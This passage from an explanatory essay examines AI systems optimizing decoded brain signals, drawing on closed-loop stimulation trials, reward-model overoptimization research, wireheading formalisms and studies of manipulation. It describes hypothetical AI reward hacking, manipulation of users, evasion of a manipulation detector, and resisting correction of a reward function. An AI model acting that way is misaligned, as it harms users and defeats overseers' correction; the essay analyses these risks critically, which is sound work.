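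In one case, no stimulation setting was acceptable. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after receiving his implant, with chaotic behavior, delusions of grandeur and serious debts. Reducing the stimulation restored his judgment but left him bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed. His options were to live in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward with fairly good physical function.

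His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off. With it off, he chose to have it on, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. He may have chosen stimulation simply because it let him move.

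No one could have used readings of B to make this choice for him. If mania raised the signal, stimulation would have scored higher because of the symptom that made him incompetent. His own reasons might have had nothing to do with the mania.

### Stimulation on a trigger

The devices described so far deliver current continuously or whenever the patient asks for it. A closed-loop device delivers it only when activity in the patient's own brain calls for it. In the simplest version, the device repeats four steps:

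1. It records activity from an electrode and calculates a biomarker, a measurement that tends to rise when symptoms are bad.
2. It compares the biomarker with a threshold that clinicians have set.
3. If the biomarker is above the threshold, and the device has not reached its daily limit, it delivers a short burst of current.
4. It goes back to recording.

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, built such a system for a 36-year-old woman whose depression had not responded to drugs or electroconvulsive therapy. They implanted ten temporary electrodes and spent ten days comparing her brain activity with her own ratings of her symptoms. Fast "gamma" activity in her amygdala was higher when her symptoms were worse. Stimulating the right ventral striatum and nearby fibres relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13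 trials. The researchers then implanted a permanent device that monitored the amygdala and stimulated the striatal site.

*Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) describes the treatment of two women with binge eating disorder and severe obesity, both of whom had regained weight after stomach surgery. To find a biomarker, the researchers put each woman in a low mood and offered her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. Slow activity in the nucleus accumbens rose in the two seconds before a bite, but not at ordinary meals. At home, whenever the women felt a craving, they swiped a magnet over the implant to save a recording.

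| | Depression | Binge eating |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 2 |
| Biomarker | Gamma activity in the right amygdala | Slow activity in the nucleus accumbens on both sides |
| Threshold | 0.8 percent of the device's full scale | 63 to 100 percent above the average of the last two minutes |
| Response | 6 seconds of current | Two 5-second bursts |
| Daily limit | 300 responses (30 minutes) | 700 responses (about 117 minutes) |
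| Outcome | Depression score fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days, and below 10 some months later | Episodes of uncontrolled eating fell by 80 and 87 percent in six months; weight fell by 5.9 and 8.2 kg |

The moving threshold in the binge-eating device helps keep sleep from triggering stimulation. Slow activity rises during both sleep and cravings, but it stays high for a long time during sleep, while a craving produces a brief burst. Suppose the two-minute average is 100 while a woman is awake, and the threshold is 80 percent above it, at 180. A burst of 190 then triggers the device. If the average rises to 170 during sleep, activity has to exceed 306. The researchers also limited stimulation to the hours between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.

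Even so, the biomarker was imprecise. The device stimulated each woman about 400 times a day, although at the start of the study they reported losing control of their eating only a few times a week. Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the slow activity was not always specific to craving. This imprecision was acceptable because an unnecessary burst lasts ten seconds and appears to do little harm.

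The current's effect on the tissue is also uncertain. High-frequency stimulation excites some neural activity and suppresses some, and Shivacharan and colleagues think its benefits probably come from disrupting abnormal signals. If so, the device helps by interrupting a reward circuit at the moment of craving rather than by raising activity there.

### How good the evidence is

These two studies had three patients and no control group, so they can show only that the method is feasible. The woman with depression could not feel the current at the setting her doctors chose, but she could still have expected to improve. The clinicians who assessed her also sometimes knew which settings were in use.

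Earlier research on depression is a reason for caution. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Widge, Malone and Dougherty, 2018) describes dramatic results from continuous stimulation when everyone knew who was receiving it, but inconsistent results in blinded trials. Researchers stopped two large trials early because interim results showed no significant difference between real stimulation and the control condition. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, attributes the inconsistency to differences between patients and argues for choosing sites for each patient and stimulating only when triggered. This is plausible, but only a controlled trial of the personalized method could confirm it. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*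 searched for studies of closed-loop implants in psychiatry and found five that qualified, each with one to five patients.

Closed-loop treatment is more advanced in Parkinson's disease, where doctors usually call it adaptive stimulation. The device tracks beta activity in the subthalamic nucleus, a rhythm that tends to strengthen when movement is slow and stiff. It increases the current when the rhythm is strong and reduces it when the rhythm is weak, within limits that a clinician sets. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025.

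Duriez, Simboli and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation in adult patients*, describe a planned pilot study in people with severe, long-lasting anorexia. If the study goes ahead, doctors will be stimulating the nucleus accumbens both in patients who eat too little and in patients who binge, so increasing activity there can hardly be the goal in both.

Focused ultrasound may make surgery unnecessary. Riis, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Durable effects of deep brain ultrasonic neuromodulation on major depression*, used it to reach the subcallosal cingulate cortex, a deep region linked to severe depression, in a 30-year-old woman. One case is little evidence of how well it works. But if the method succeeds, the cost and danger of brain surgery will no longer prevent healthy people from seeking the kind of adjustment Synofzik refused.

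### Regulating a signal and maximizing it

Closed-loop devices use brain signals differently from Donoso's objective, though a supporter might cite them as a precedent because they seem to help people. These devices use the biomarker only to time an action that clinicians have already chosen. An AI system trained to maximize B would search through a vast number of possible answers, including ones that no researcher had considered when checking whether B tracks value.

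A closed-loop device also limits how much stimulation a patient receives. The woman with depression had an average of 468 detections a day, but her device could respond to at most 300 of them, because her doctors did not want evening stimulation to disturb her sleep. Even if the detector had malfunctioned and fired constantly, she would have received only 30 minutes of weak current a day. Portenoy's patient had no such limit. In the depression study, doubling the current from 1 to 2 milliamps made the stimulation noticeable and worsened the response in some trials.

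Doctors judge these treatments by outcomes other than the biomarker. Shivacharan and colleagues counted eating episodes and weighed the women, and activity in the nucleus accumbens doesn't affect the reading on a scale. The check is less independent in depression, because the current can directly lift a patient's mood, which is part of what a depression rating scale measures. A broad rating scale still offers some protection if it also covers symptoms such as fatigue and guilt. Donoso's objective includes people's ratings alongside B, but they are part of the score that training pushes up, so they can't serve as a separate check.

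Doctors can also switch a stimulator off, whereas earlier psychiatric surgery destroyed tissue permanently, but someone has to be willing to switch it off. Portenoy's patient could have turned down her own dial at any time, and Denys had to overrule a patient who wanted the current left on. A company would have much less reason than a doctor to refuse users who asked for more of a pleasant product.

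The depression device would become unsafe if an AI system controlled its settings and had the objective of minimizing detections per day. The system might find a better pattern of stimulation and relieve the woman's depression. But it could also raise the detection threshold from 0.8 percent of the scale to 100 percent, which would reduce detections to almost zero that day and leave her untreated.

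## What happens when an optimizer pushes a brain signal upward

A system that maximizes a brain signal could take shortcuts, just as an AI system in charge of the depression device could. The assistant with 1,000 candidate videos can raise its viewer's decoded value in at least six ways, only one of which is giving her something better.

### Ways to raise the score

| What the assistant does | Why the score rises | Example |
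|---|---|---|
| Improves her situation | What she gets is worth more to her | It finds a film she will love |
| Finds stimuli that drive the signal | Some sights and sounds activate the recorded region whatever they are worth to her | It favours close-ups of faces and sudden noises |
| Changes her | Habit or sensitization makes her want the same thing more | It gets her used to watching whenever she is bored |
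| Lowers her expectations | A signal that tracks prediction error rises when she expects less | It plays three dull clips before a decent one |
| Removes alternatives | The brain scales its response to the other options available | It hides the films she would like better |
| Exploits the decoder | The decoder responds to something other than a value signal | It adds a flicker that shifts her EEG |

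Suppose the measured brain signal is m = v + e, where v is the person's subjective value and e is measurement error. An optimizer can raise m by raising either term. Flicker and sudden noises add to e, so a better decoder would help with those. It would not help when the optimizer changes what the person wants, because that raises v itself.

The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, and dull clips to play before a film are easier to find than good films. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes.

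### The best of 1,000

Suppose worth and score are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. The highest of 1,000 scores will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average. If score and worth correlate at r, the highest-scoring video's expected worth is about 3.24r standard deviations above average.

If the errors vary as much as the worth does, r is about 0.71 and the expected gain is 2.29 standard deviations. If r is only 0.3, the gain is 0.97, and a video that good still beats about 83 percent of the others. So even a weak signal can be useful for choosing among ordinary videos.

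The assistant's records would make the viewer's evening look better than it was. With r at 0.71, the winning score is about 4.58 times the standard deviation of worth, and half of that score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent, normally distributed errors. The share of a high score that reflects real worth equals the variance of worth divided by the variance of the score.

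Other kinds of error do much more damage. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are uncommon but far more likely than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that a video's error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1. One video in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Worth still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected worth of the top-scoring video, in standard deviations above average:

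| Videos searched | Normal errors (r = 0.71) | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | About 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | About 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | About 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching harder makes the result worse. Practically no video is worth 10 standard deviations more than average, but plenty have errors that large, so a very high score is almost always due to error. The winner among 1,000 videos typically scores about 38 but is worth about as much as a video picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for errors that are independent of worth and have much heavier tails.

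Ordinary validation could easily miss the problem. A researcher who checked the decoder on 50 videos would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no error above 10.

Even without heavy tails, errors can do harm if their size depends on how good the option is. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the top-scoring video of 1,000 will almost always be a middling one whose score was raised by noise. Zhang and colleagues' image decoder could have this weakness, because they dropped the images that people rated inconsistently, which were probably the middling ones.

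### What happened with reward models

Chatbot developers have already seen training push too hard on a learned score. To measure the effect cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small model and scored the same answers with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

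When the system simply generated n answers and picked the one with the highest score, this formula fitted the large model's score well:

true score = d(a − bd)

Here a and b depend on the small reward model, and d is the square root of the drift. Drift is the average of the log ratio in Donoso's penalty, so it measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. Picking the best of n answers produces a drift of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the system picks from about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried.

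Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain why the true score fell, because they would only make it rise more slowly. The small models must have been wrong in ways that optimization could find.

Larger reward models and more data made the problem less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Brain datasets are often about that small. Zhang and colleagues had 1,300 labelled recordings, which was enough for their decoder to beat guessing on ordinary images. That result is little evidence of how the decoder would perform on images that an optimizer had selected to score well.

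*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the amount of drift the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million roughly doubles that amount and raises the best achievable gain by about 41 percent. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

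In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, the upper limit on optimization depends on how many answers people have judged, and replacing each judgment with a perfect brain reading would not raise it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes richer brain data will allow much stronger optimization. But the model treats each answer's worth as unrelated to every other's, so brain data could still help if a reward model learned something from them that applied to new answers.

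### Why a drift penalty may not help

Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty like the one in Donoso's objective had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose the original model gives a certain strange answer one time in a million, and the decoder mistakenly scores it 10,000. If training raises its frequency to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 10. The drift is only about 0.001 × ln(1,000), or 0.007, because the other 99.9 percent of answers are the same as before. Users would get no benefit from the higher score. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, more extreme versions of this example can raise the average score without limit while the drift shrinks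 toward zero.

If the score has light tails, a little drift can raise it only slightly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. When they searched one of them for high-scoring gibberish, the text they found scored only modestly and was so improbable that the drift penalty would have ruled it out.

A brain term could remove this protection. If B has heavy tails, so does the total r + αB, however small the weight α is. A weight of 0.01 only means that an error in B must be 100 times as large to add the same amount to the total. EEG could plausibly produce such errors, because a blink or a clenched jaw can produce much larger voltages at the scalp than the brain does.

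The simplest fix is to cap the signal. Zhang and colleagues' decoder is already capped, since its output is a probability between 0 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap does harm when the real benefits are heavy-tailed too, as they are for a stock trader who makes most of her money on a few trades. Much of an assistant's value might come from rare conversations, such as one that persuades someone to see a doctor in time, and a capped signal might give that conversation no higher a score than a good joke.

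Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They observe that designers choose a measure because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive as usual. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the measure serves the real goal less well than ordinary behaviour did.

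Their penalty uses chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily. For the strange answer above, it comes to about 1 instead of 0.007. It applies to the situations a system brings about as well as to its individual actions, so it would penalize an assistant for leaving the viewer alone with her screen every night, even if each recommendation looked normal. The penalty worked better than the standard one in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in chatbot training. But it would also penalize an unusually good life, and someone would have to decide which ordinary life to compare the viewer's with.

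### Pictures that drive neurons

Images, like electrodes, can push brain activity past its usual range. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. They used an artificial neural network to predict how each recording site would respond to an image, then searched for images that would make a chosen site fire as strongly as possible. When the monkeys saw these images, activity at the targeted sites rose beyond naturally occurring levels. The method could also control the sites in a population partly independently of one another.

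*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reuses the recordings and describes the ordinary images shown to the three monkeys as objects such as cars, faces and fruit on natural backgrounds. The optimized images were synthetic pixel patterns, so the strongest known stimulus for a site doesn't have to resemble anything the animal would see in life.

An optimizer can drive neurons without a model of them and without anyone understanding how they work. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a computer showed monkeys a batch of images for a tenth of a second each, scored every image by the live firing rate of a neuron in the visual system, and used the scores to generate the next batch.

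These experiments raised visual responses, not value signals. The same is true of *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, in which researchers used encoding models to select or generate images that would activate visual regions in people, then checked the results with fMRI. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to emotion, as it describes generating images to raise the response that an encoding model predicts for the amygdala. But more amygdala activity isn't always good, since one kind was associated with worse symptoms in the depression patient.

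According to Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan's team was extending the method to a visual area that feeds into the amygdala. He hoped that good models of emotion-related neurons could one day help treat mood disorders. Such models would also be useful for selling advertising.

### MindPilot

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried a version with people and scalp EEG. Ten participants each memorized a target picture. The system then showed them other pictures, compared the EEG response to each with the response expected for the target, and generated new pictures similar to those with the closest match. Participants rated how closely each picture resembled their target, and their ratings rose over ten rounds.

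EEG can therefore steer an image generator towards something specific, though the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues compared the EEG scores with the ratings for only six of the ten participants. They excluded the other four for poor recordings but did not document a numerical cutoff. Many of their other tests replaced people with computer models that predict EEG.

The system was matching the content of a picture, not how much someone valued it. In a separate task, Li and colleagues did try to make people feel better, using the participants' ratings as feedback instead of their EEG. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. The conference abstract doesn't mention that this task used ratings as feedback, so a reader could easily conclude that the system had improved people's moods by optimizing a brain signal.

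They also acknowledge that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG. This matters little when someone can say whether the picture looks right. But a system that optimized pictures to produce the EEG pattern associated with satisfaction could produce that pattern with a picture that satisfies nobody.

### Optimizing with nobody in the room

Encoding models let an optimizer search for videos without waiting for anyone to watch them. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that predicts fMRI responses to videos and won a 2025 competition for such models. Its successor reproduced a variety of established findings about vision and language, and can replace volunteers in some experiments. An assistant could use such a model to test a million edits of a video overnight.

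A search that large would find inputs where the encoding model is wrong, as happened with an image that showed no face but for which TRIBE v2 predicted a strong response in the face area. If a value decoder then reads the predicted response, it adds its own errors to the encoding model's.

Turning thousands of predicted responses into one score also creates loopholes. Sahu and Pandey used the root mean square of TRIBE's predictions at 20,484 points on the brain's surface as a possible measure of engagement. Squaring removes the sign, so a predicted response of −2 counts as much as one of +2. An optimizer could therefore raise the score by suppressing activity across half the cortex. Sahu and Pandey offered the measure as a hypothesis to test, and it failed to predict what viewers replayed, but a company might use a measure like this without testing it.

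For now, the tools for optimizing predicted brain activity are better developed than models of value. d'Ascoli and colleagues applied TRIBE to perception and comprehension, not to how much people want what they are watching.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In 2002 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed programming superintelligent machines to maximize human happiness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the best-known objection, which Heylighen (2026) retells in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Happy people tend to smile, so the machine might measure its success by counting smiling faces. The most efficient way to raise that count would be to fill the universe with microscopic smileys. Hibbard and others replied that a machine would hardly be intelligent if it reduced happiness to smileys.

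This reply confuses a machine's knowledge with its goals. A very capable system would surely know that smileys aren't happy, but it would still make them if its training had rewarded smiles.

Measuring the brain would rule out smileys, since they have no vmPFC to record, but an optimizer could still use electrodes to hold people's brains in whatever state scored highest.

Heylighen's own, broader objection is that pursuing a goal in the real world means keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits, and no single number can capture them all. Doctors manage a stimulator in roughly this way, checking a patient's sleep, mood and behaviour without trying to maximize any of them.

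### Wireheading in equations

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formal account:

r = d(u(s))

Here s is the state of the world, u(s) is how good s really is, and d is any distortion between u(s) and the reward r that the AI system receives. Normally d changes nothing. A chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so it tries to win. But a program that can alter its own reward sensor can make d output 1 whatever happens on the board, so if it maximizes r, it has no reason to prefer winning.

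Hibbard's later paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proposes that a system score the state of the world, as its own model represents it, instead of the reward it expects to receive. A chess program built this way would gain nothing by tampering with its sensor, because tampering doesn't win the game. But someone has to write down the utility function, which is easy for chess and extremely hard for a good life.

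Everitt and Hutter let the system learn u from its rewards, but forbid any action that would make the rewards it expects inconsistent with its beliefs about u. If the program isn't sure whether a position is a win, for example, an action that guarantees a reward of 1 must be interfering with the evidence. In a small simulation, an ordinary agent always chose to distort its reward to the maximum, while the constrained agent was usually left with only actions that didn't distort the reward. They call this a tentative start because the theory covers only one action followed by one reward.

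### Judging plans by current values

Everitt, Hutter and their later co-authors study a remedy for systems that might change the reward function itself. The system scores every future state with the reward function it has now, and ignores whatever function it might have by then:

value of a plan = R_now(s₁) + R_now(s₂) + R_now(s₃) + …

Suppose the viewer currently values an evening with a friend at 8 and an evening of videos at 5. An assistant could spend a month building her video habit, after which she would value an evening of videos at 12 and one with the friend at 3. The plan yields 12 an evening by her later values. But the assistant uses her present values, so it rejects the plan for replacing evenings worth 8 with evenings worth 5.

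The remedy has two versions. In one, the system takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, which gives it a reason to protect the present function, even from people trying to correct it. In the other, the system plans as though the present function will always guide it, so it has no reason to cause or resist a change. The remedy works only under certain assumptions, including that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the AI system's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself.

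Both assumptions are reasonable for a computer program, but not for a person's brain. Her values affect the world through her actions. Suppose she wants to be fit, and the assistant could make her love running. She would then run more, which scores well by her present values, so the assistant still has a reason to change her tastes. She also cares about what she will want in the future. If she hopes to stop craving cigarettes, or to keep loving her husband, her present values give the assistant a reason to influence her later ones.

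The assistant can run a reward program on any future it can imagine, but it can't run the viewer's brain, which responds only to what she sees, hears or imagines. To judge a plan by her current values, the assistant would need a saved model of how she would respond, and for as long as it used that model, it would favor plans the model overrated. Updating the model would fix some errors, but it would also incorporate any changes the assistant had caused in her values.

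It is also unclear which values count as current. A user might want her video app locked when asked at noon and unlocked when asked at midnight. An assistant that measured her values at midnight would protect her wish to keep watching. One that saved her values at 15 and used them for life would never learn that she had come to love opera.

Even with the right values, the assistant could deceive her. Everitt and colleagues treat feeding false information to a reward function as a separate problem. One of their solutions is to base the reward on the AI system's own beliefs about the world. This could work if the reward function is a computer program, but a brain can't read the assistant's beliefs, so the assistant would have to describe the world to her and then measure her response. Good news, like the letter about the daughter, would then score well whether or not it was true.

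They also propose using the values a person would have had if the system had followed some harmless policy. For the viewer, that might mean estimating what she would want after a year with an app that listed videos by date. This avoids rewarding the assistant for changes it causes, and still lets her change in other ways. But it requires a good prediction of how a year of different videos would have affected her, and the list by date would have shaped her tastes too.

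## Whether manipulation could be told apart from real benefit

A letter telling a mother that her daughter has recovered would produce the same readings in the mother's brain whether it was true or false, but she could find out which by calling her daughter. An AI assistant's influence is usually harder to check. To reward benefit without rewarding manipulation, developers have to decide what counts as manipulation and what evidence would reveal it.

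### What counts as manipulation

Experts often define manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest, rational persuasion (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). Philosophers have tried to define it more exactly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their accounts into a few types.

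In one family of theories, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. A subliminal message that made people buy cola would be a clear case, though such messages don't work as well as people imagine. Most manipulation is more ordinary, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But this definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, which are manipulative and easy to notice. Covering every non-rational influence would make the definition too broad, because dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

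Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. This account doesn't easily cover a teenager who openly nags for a phone, since nobody is deceived.

Joel Rudinow's definition covers both cases, because it counts either deception or playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation. A doctor plays on a supposed weakness, for example, when he makes clear that he will be upset if an easily intimidated patient refuses a drug.

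A different approach looks at the influencer. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant of this kind. Noggle's account requires an intention to influence, which an AI system may not have in the ordinary sense. Michael Klenk's version requires only negligence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether his method gives the target good reasons. This fits a system trained only to raise a value signal quite well, since its training doesn't reward giving good reasons.

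| Manipulation is | An assistant might | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reasoning | Add a flicker that nobody notices | Whether the viewer noticed it, and how she would respond if she did |
| Trickery | Claim falsely that a film is about to leave the service | What she came to believe, and whether it is true |
| Playing on a weakness | Suggest another video when she is lonely at one in the morning | Whether the suggestion works only because she is lonely |
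| Negligent influence | Use whatever raises its score | What its developers rewarded |

A reading of how much she values the next video provides none of this evidence.

Manipulation also isn't always harmful. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend guilt-trips her into staying away. The friend has manipulated her and probably helped her. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) therefore treats whether an influence is manipulative and whether it benefits the user as separate questions, and a developer needs to answer both.

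### The same wine at two prices

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known demonstration that a misleading cue can raise a value signal. Twenty volunteers in a scanner tasted what they thought were five wines, identified by price. There were only three, because a $5 wine was also presented as a $45 wine, and a $90 wine was also presented as a $10 one.

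People said the wines tasted better at the higher prices, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) was higher too. When they later tasted the same samples without prices, they rated the cheapest wine highest, according to Caltech.

Suppose a decoder gives the $5 wine a reading of 7 when its label says $45, and gives the same reading to a different, honestly labelled wine that the drinker likes better. An AI system that receives only the readings must treat the two wines alike. In general, if a better product and a misleading cue produce the same readings equally often, no score calculated from those readings can be used to tell them apart. If one in ten high readings comes from a misleading cue, a developer who sees a high reading can conclude only that there is a one-in-ten chance that a misleading cue produced it.

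This argument is valid, but it applies only if the readings are the same. Plassmann and colleagues found that a price label and a reported improvement in taste are both associated with more OFC activity, which doesn't prove that the full patterns of activity match. The argument also applies only to someone who has no information besides the signal. The experimenters knew which labels were false because they had chosen them.

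Zhu gives a broader version that includes people's choices. Let a be a person's actions, n her neural data, and M and M′ two models of how she decides. If

P(a, n | M) = P(a, n | M′)

in every situation that researchers have observed, the data can't favour either model. One model might treat an expensive label as part of what the drinker enjoys, and the other might treat it as a source of mistakes, much like the two explanations of the woman who locked her video app. A new situation, such as a blind tasting, would help only if the models predict different results there.

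### Whether the pleasure was real

The expensive label may have done the drinkers some good. Baba Shiv, one of the researchers, said that price "can actually affect real quality" (Stanford News' *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008)). His colleague Antonio Rangel was more careful, telling Caltech that the only hard finding was higher activity in a region thought to encode pleasantness, though he found it hard to believe that the experience hadn't changed.

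Rangel also suggested that the brain might work this way because its measurements of taste are noisy and expensive wine tends to be better, so taking the price into account should usually improve the estimate. If he is right, the experiment is a case of trickery, because the false label gives a sensible process false evidence rather than bypassing it.

If the pleasure was real, and pleasure is what makes a life good, a volunteer who drank the wine for free was slightly better off. A customer who paid $45 for the $5 bottle would have had the same pleasure but $40 less to spend on other things.

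A replication complicates this. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, gave 30 people identical wines with price labels from €3 to €18. The average rating was 4.19 with the €3 label, 5.21 with the €18 label, and 5.03 in a blind tasting a week later. So most of the difference between the two labels came from the €3 label making the wine seem worse.

An assistant selling a €3 wine could therefore get about four fifths of the benefit of the €18 label by not mentioning the price, without saying anything false. One could call this manipulation, because it hides something the drinker would want to know, or a kindness, because it lets her taste the wine without prejudice, but her ratings would rise by the same amount either way.

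### What a wider recording might reveal

Brain activity outside the valuation regions might show how an influence worked. *Expensive Wine Just Tastes Better* (Obert, 2008) reports that price did not change activity in the primary taste areas in the original experiment. A monitor could look for the same mismatch, in which activity rises in the valuation regions but does not change in the taste areas. But Schmidt and colleagues found stronger responses to expensive labels in the insula, which contains the primary taste cortex, so the mismatch may not be reliable.

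Schmidt and colleagues also found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the ventral striatum and the anterior prefrontal cortex together mediated part of the effect of price on ratings. The anterior prefrontal cortex has been linked to regulating emotions and combining new information with memories. Activity there might show that the drinker's expectations had shaped her enjoyment. However, a true price also shapes expectations, presumably in the same way, so the recording could show that the label mattered without showing that it was false.

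*What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* provides some support for recording more of the brain. The researchers compared wines that people found equally pleasant but that differed in alcohol content. They found no difference in OFC activity, but did find differences in the right insula and the cerebellum. So two experiences with the same value can look different elsewhere in the brain. That is encouraging, although the difference came from the wines themselves and not from deception.

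Even a good detector might fail once an AI assistant trains against it. Suppose the detector catches 90 out of 100 misleading cues, and a developer rewards the assistant for raising the value signal without setting off the detector. The assistant would tend to find the ten cues that the detector misses.

Richer recordings could also make manipulation easier. In a subset of 17 participants, Schmidt and colleagues found that people whose valuation regions responded more strongly to winning money also showed larger effects of price in those regions. A company with such data could show its most misleading labels to the people most likely to respond.

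### What neuromarketers do

Neuromarketing uses brain and bodily measurements to design and sell products. According to Zhu, private companies use it to adjust advertisements to produce more reward-related activity. This is a slow, manual version of optimizing a value signal.

The documented cases are less dramatic. Campbell's redesigned its soup labels after a two-year project that the Wall Street Journal described in 2010. While shoppers looked at the labels and shelves, researchers measured their heart rate, sweating, breathing and posture, but not their brain activity. The company then made its logo smaller, added steam to the pictures of soup and removed the spoon. These changes seem harmless, though they didn't improve the soup itself.

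NeuroFocus used EEG to test a Cheetos commercial in which a woman drops the orange snacks into someone else's white laundry. People in a focus group said they disliked the prank, but the firm concluded from the EEG that viewers enjoyed it. The firm may have been right, since people hide their enjoyment of mean pranks from strangers, or it may have mistaken surprise or attention for enjoyment. Outsiders couldn't check because its method was proprietary.

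The published evidence supports only the claim that some measurements improve some forecasts for groups, although vendors often suggest that they can find out what customers really want. In a 2015 comparison led by Vinod Venkatraman, fMRI added the most to ordinary questionnaires in explaining how well television advertisements worked. But fMRI is also the most expensive method, and much of the industry sells EEG, eye tracking and bodily measurements. Academic research may also have little influence on business. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures* notes that companies appear to use little of what researchers know when they set prices.

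The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its effects. An AI system that tests thousands of messages on each person might be more effective than the campaigns he studied, so his conclusion is only somewhat reassuring.

Defenders of neuromarketing also reasonably argue that it can help people. A company could learn from brain recordings that a control panel confuses drivers or that a medicine tastes worse than patients admit. Governments could use the recordings to choose better messages about health or saving for retirement. In a 2012 study led by Emily Falk, about 30 smokers watched three anti-smoking campaigns in a scanner. The campaigns ranked in the same order by activity in the medial prefrontal cortex as by the increase in calls to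 a quitting helpline, but the smokers ranked them differently in their own ratings.

But the same method could help a tobacco company choose between three cigarette advertisements. The helpline campaign is better because smoking is dangerous and many smokers want to quit, and neither fact came from the scans.

### Tests that look beyond the signal

A developer could try to tell manipulation from real benefit using evidence from outside the brain recording. Five tests seem promising, but each fails in some cases.

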